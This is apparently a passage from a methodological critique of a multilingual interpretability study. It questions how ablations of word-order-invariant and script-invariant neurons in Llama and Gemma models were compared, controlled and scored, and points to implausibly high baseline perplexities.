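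The comparison in the abstract is also indirect. Verma and colleagues ablated groups of neurons that happened to differ in their average typological scores, rather than selecting individual neurons by score. A group with a high average can still contain many neurons with low scores. The results therefore show that a group with better typological alignment can matter less, but not how much the best-aligned neurons matter. A direct test would ablate the best-aligned neurons and, separately, an equal number of order-invariant ones, matched by layer and average activation, and compare the damage.

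### Unequal groups

The groups probably differ a lot in size. If 75% of a language's neurons are order-invariant, that group is three times as large as the order-sensitive one. In the script test, the script-bound group is about four times as large as the script-invariant one in Llama 3.2 1B and one and a half times as large in Llama 3 8B. So in most of the Llama comparisons, the larger group also had the larger effect.

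The random controls show that removing this many randomly chosen neurons does little harm in Llama, but not what would happen if the selected groups were equally large. Size alone is unlikely to explain the Hindi result in Llama 3.2 1B, where zeroing the order-invariant neurons raised the loss by 1.02 nats and zeroing the order-sensitive ones raised it by 0.08. The effects differ 13-fold, while the groups differ in size perhaps threefold. Redundancy could explain the rest if the damage appears only once most of a language's neurons are gone. Zeroing random subsets of the order-invariant neurons, each as large as the order-sensitive group, would settle whether group size explains the result.

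Order-invariant neurons may also be more active. A neuron far above LAPE's activity threshold will probably qualify in both runs, while one near the threshold may qualify in only one. Setting a highly active neuron to zero changes its activation more than zeroing a less active one. So zeroing the order-invariant neurons could do more damage because they are more active than other language neurons, regardless of how they respond to shuffling.

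A result from the distribution-based study makes this plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, 989 neurons were selected by both that study's method and LAPE, and another 3,598 by LAPE alone. Removing the neurons on both lists raised the loss on the target language by an average of 0.265 nats, about 2.6 times the 0.103 nats from removing the LAPE-only neurons, although there were only about a quarter as many. Selection by both methods was therefore associated with greater importance here, even though the researchers had not changed the text.

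The script test is evidence against this explanation, because script-invariant neurons also passed two selections but had little effect in Llama. A better control would be to run LAPE on two samples of ordinary text. If intervening on the neurons that appear on both lists does much more damage than intervening on those that appear on only one, the shuffling result may have little to do with word order.

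### Two kinds of ablation

Verma and colleagues zeroed neurons in the word-order test but replaced their activations with another language's averages in the script test, so the contrast between the results could come from the method. The distribution-based study tried both methods on the same LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Zeroing raised the loss by 0.12 nats for French, 0.28 for Chinese and 0.41 for Vietnamese, while mean replacement raised it by 0.14, 0.33 and 0.92. Mean replacement did at least as much damage as zeroing in every language, so it probably does not explain why the script-invariant neurons seemed unimportant.

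However, that study averaged activations over six other languages, while Verma and colleagues used only English. Averages over six languages may remove the signal for the original language without strongly favouring another. English averages could push the model towards English and make a complete switch more likely. This could be why Llama 3.2 1B mixed scripts in one test and switched to English in the other, even if many of the ablated neurons were the same.

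### Random controls and statistical tests

The random controls for Gemma are unstable. In the word-order test, their ratios range from 0.15 to 3.15, so zeroing one random set cut perplexity by 85% and zeroing another more than tripled it. Most of the results for Gemma's selected groups fall within this range, including the ratio of 3.05 for order-invariant English neurons, so the word-order results for Gemma are weak evidence. The Hindi exception in the script test also falls within this range, although its own control was close to 1. Some random sets may have included a few neurons with unusually large activations, but checking this would require more draws.

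Comparing a group with an unstable control can also be misleading. Zeroing the order-invariant Chinese neurons in Gemma lowered perplexity by 16%, but the random control lowered it by 85%, so zeroing the group appears harmful by comparison. The two English controls in the same test are both 0.312 to three decimal places. If the order-invariant and order-sensitive groups differ in size, a single random set cannot match both.

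Many of the reported p-values are extremely small, the smallest being about $10^{-130}$. The tests compare the effects of a selected group and a random group on the same 100 sentences, so a low p-value shows that those two groups have different effects, but not that the selected group differs from most random groups. Verma and colleagues do not mention drawing more than one random group per comparison. The distribution-based study drew three random groups and matched them to the selected neurons by layer and by how far the intervention moved each activation.

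Treating the 100 sentences as independent also overstates the certainty of the result, because neighbouring sentences in the published examples often come from the same news story, such as two about a footballer's time at Barcelona. All 100 come from the development set that Verma and colleagues used to select the neurons, so the results might be weaker on new text.

### Implausibly high perplexities

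The normal perplexities seem far too high, especially for Llama 3.2 1B. Verma and colleagues report both the ratio and the change in perplexity for most ablations, which gives a rough estimate of the level before the ablation:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{clean}}\approx\frac{\Delta\text{PPL}}{\text{ratio}-1}.$$

Zeroing the order-invariant English neurons raised perplexity by 272.3, to 1.116 times its original value, so the baseline perplexity was about 2,350. The model's other English results give baselines between 2,260 and 2,400. The estimated baselines are roughly 1,000 to 3,700 for Hindi and 4,400 to 13,000 for Chinese. For Llama 3 8B and Gemma, they are mostly in the hundreds.

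The check is only approximate because the average of the ratios can differ from the ratio of the averages. If perplexity rises from 100 to 200 on one sentence and falls from 1,000 to 700 on another, the average ratio is 1.35 but average perplexity has fallen by 100. Similarly, for Gemma's order-invariant Hindi neurons, the average ratio was 1.11 but perplexity fell by 34 on average. However, the English estimates for Llama 3.2 1B agree too closely for this problem to have affected them much.

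Other models do far better on similar text. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that BLOOM-1.1B, an older model of about the same size, has perplexities of 36.7 for English and 75.7 for Chinese on FLORES-200. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), models trained on only 100 MB of text had perplexities between 19 and 40 on the FLORES+ domains. Perplexities are not strictly comparable between models that divide text into different tokens, but that would not explain a 60-fold difference.

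Scoring the model's own output would not explain the high values either, since a model usually assigns high probabilities to text it writes. Possible causes include omitting the special token that normally opens a text and counting the padding tokens that make all sentences in a batch equally long. In either case, the ratios would partly reflect how the ablations affect a model in an abnormal state. The mixed-script words do not depend on the perplexity calculation, so they are stronger evidence that the order-invariant neurons affect how the model writes Hindi.

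### Other tests of invariance

No other group appears to have repeated these ablations. Karne cites the study but only compared which sparse features were active, without ablating any.

In the translation models of Bau and colleagues, neurons with close counterparts in other models mattered much more than those with the weakest counterparts. This gives some support to the idea that stability predicts importance, but it concerns stability across models, so it does not show which text changes would identify important neurons.

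Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether the same attention heads matter across languages. The heads that most affected the choice of script in Hindi largely matched those in Arabic, although the two languages use different scripts. Patching these heads in Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese switched the output's script in most of the languages, while patching random heads had almost no effect. The heads are stable across languages, yet they control a superficial feature, the script. Because Gurgurov and colleagues chose the heads for their causal effects, the experiment shows that important components can be invariant across languages, but it does not show that invariance predicts importance.
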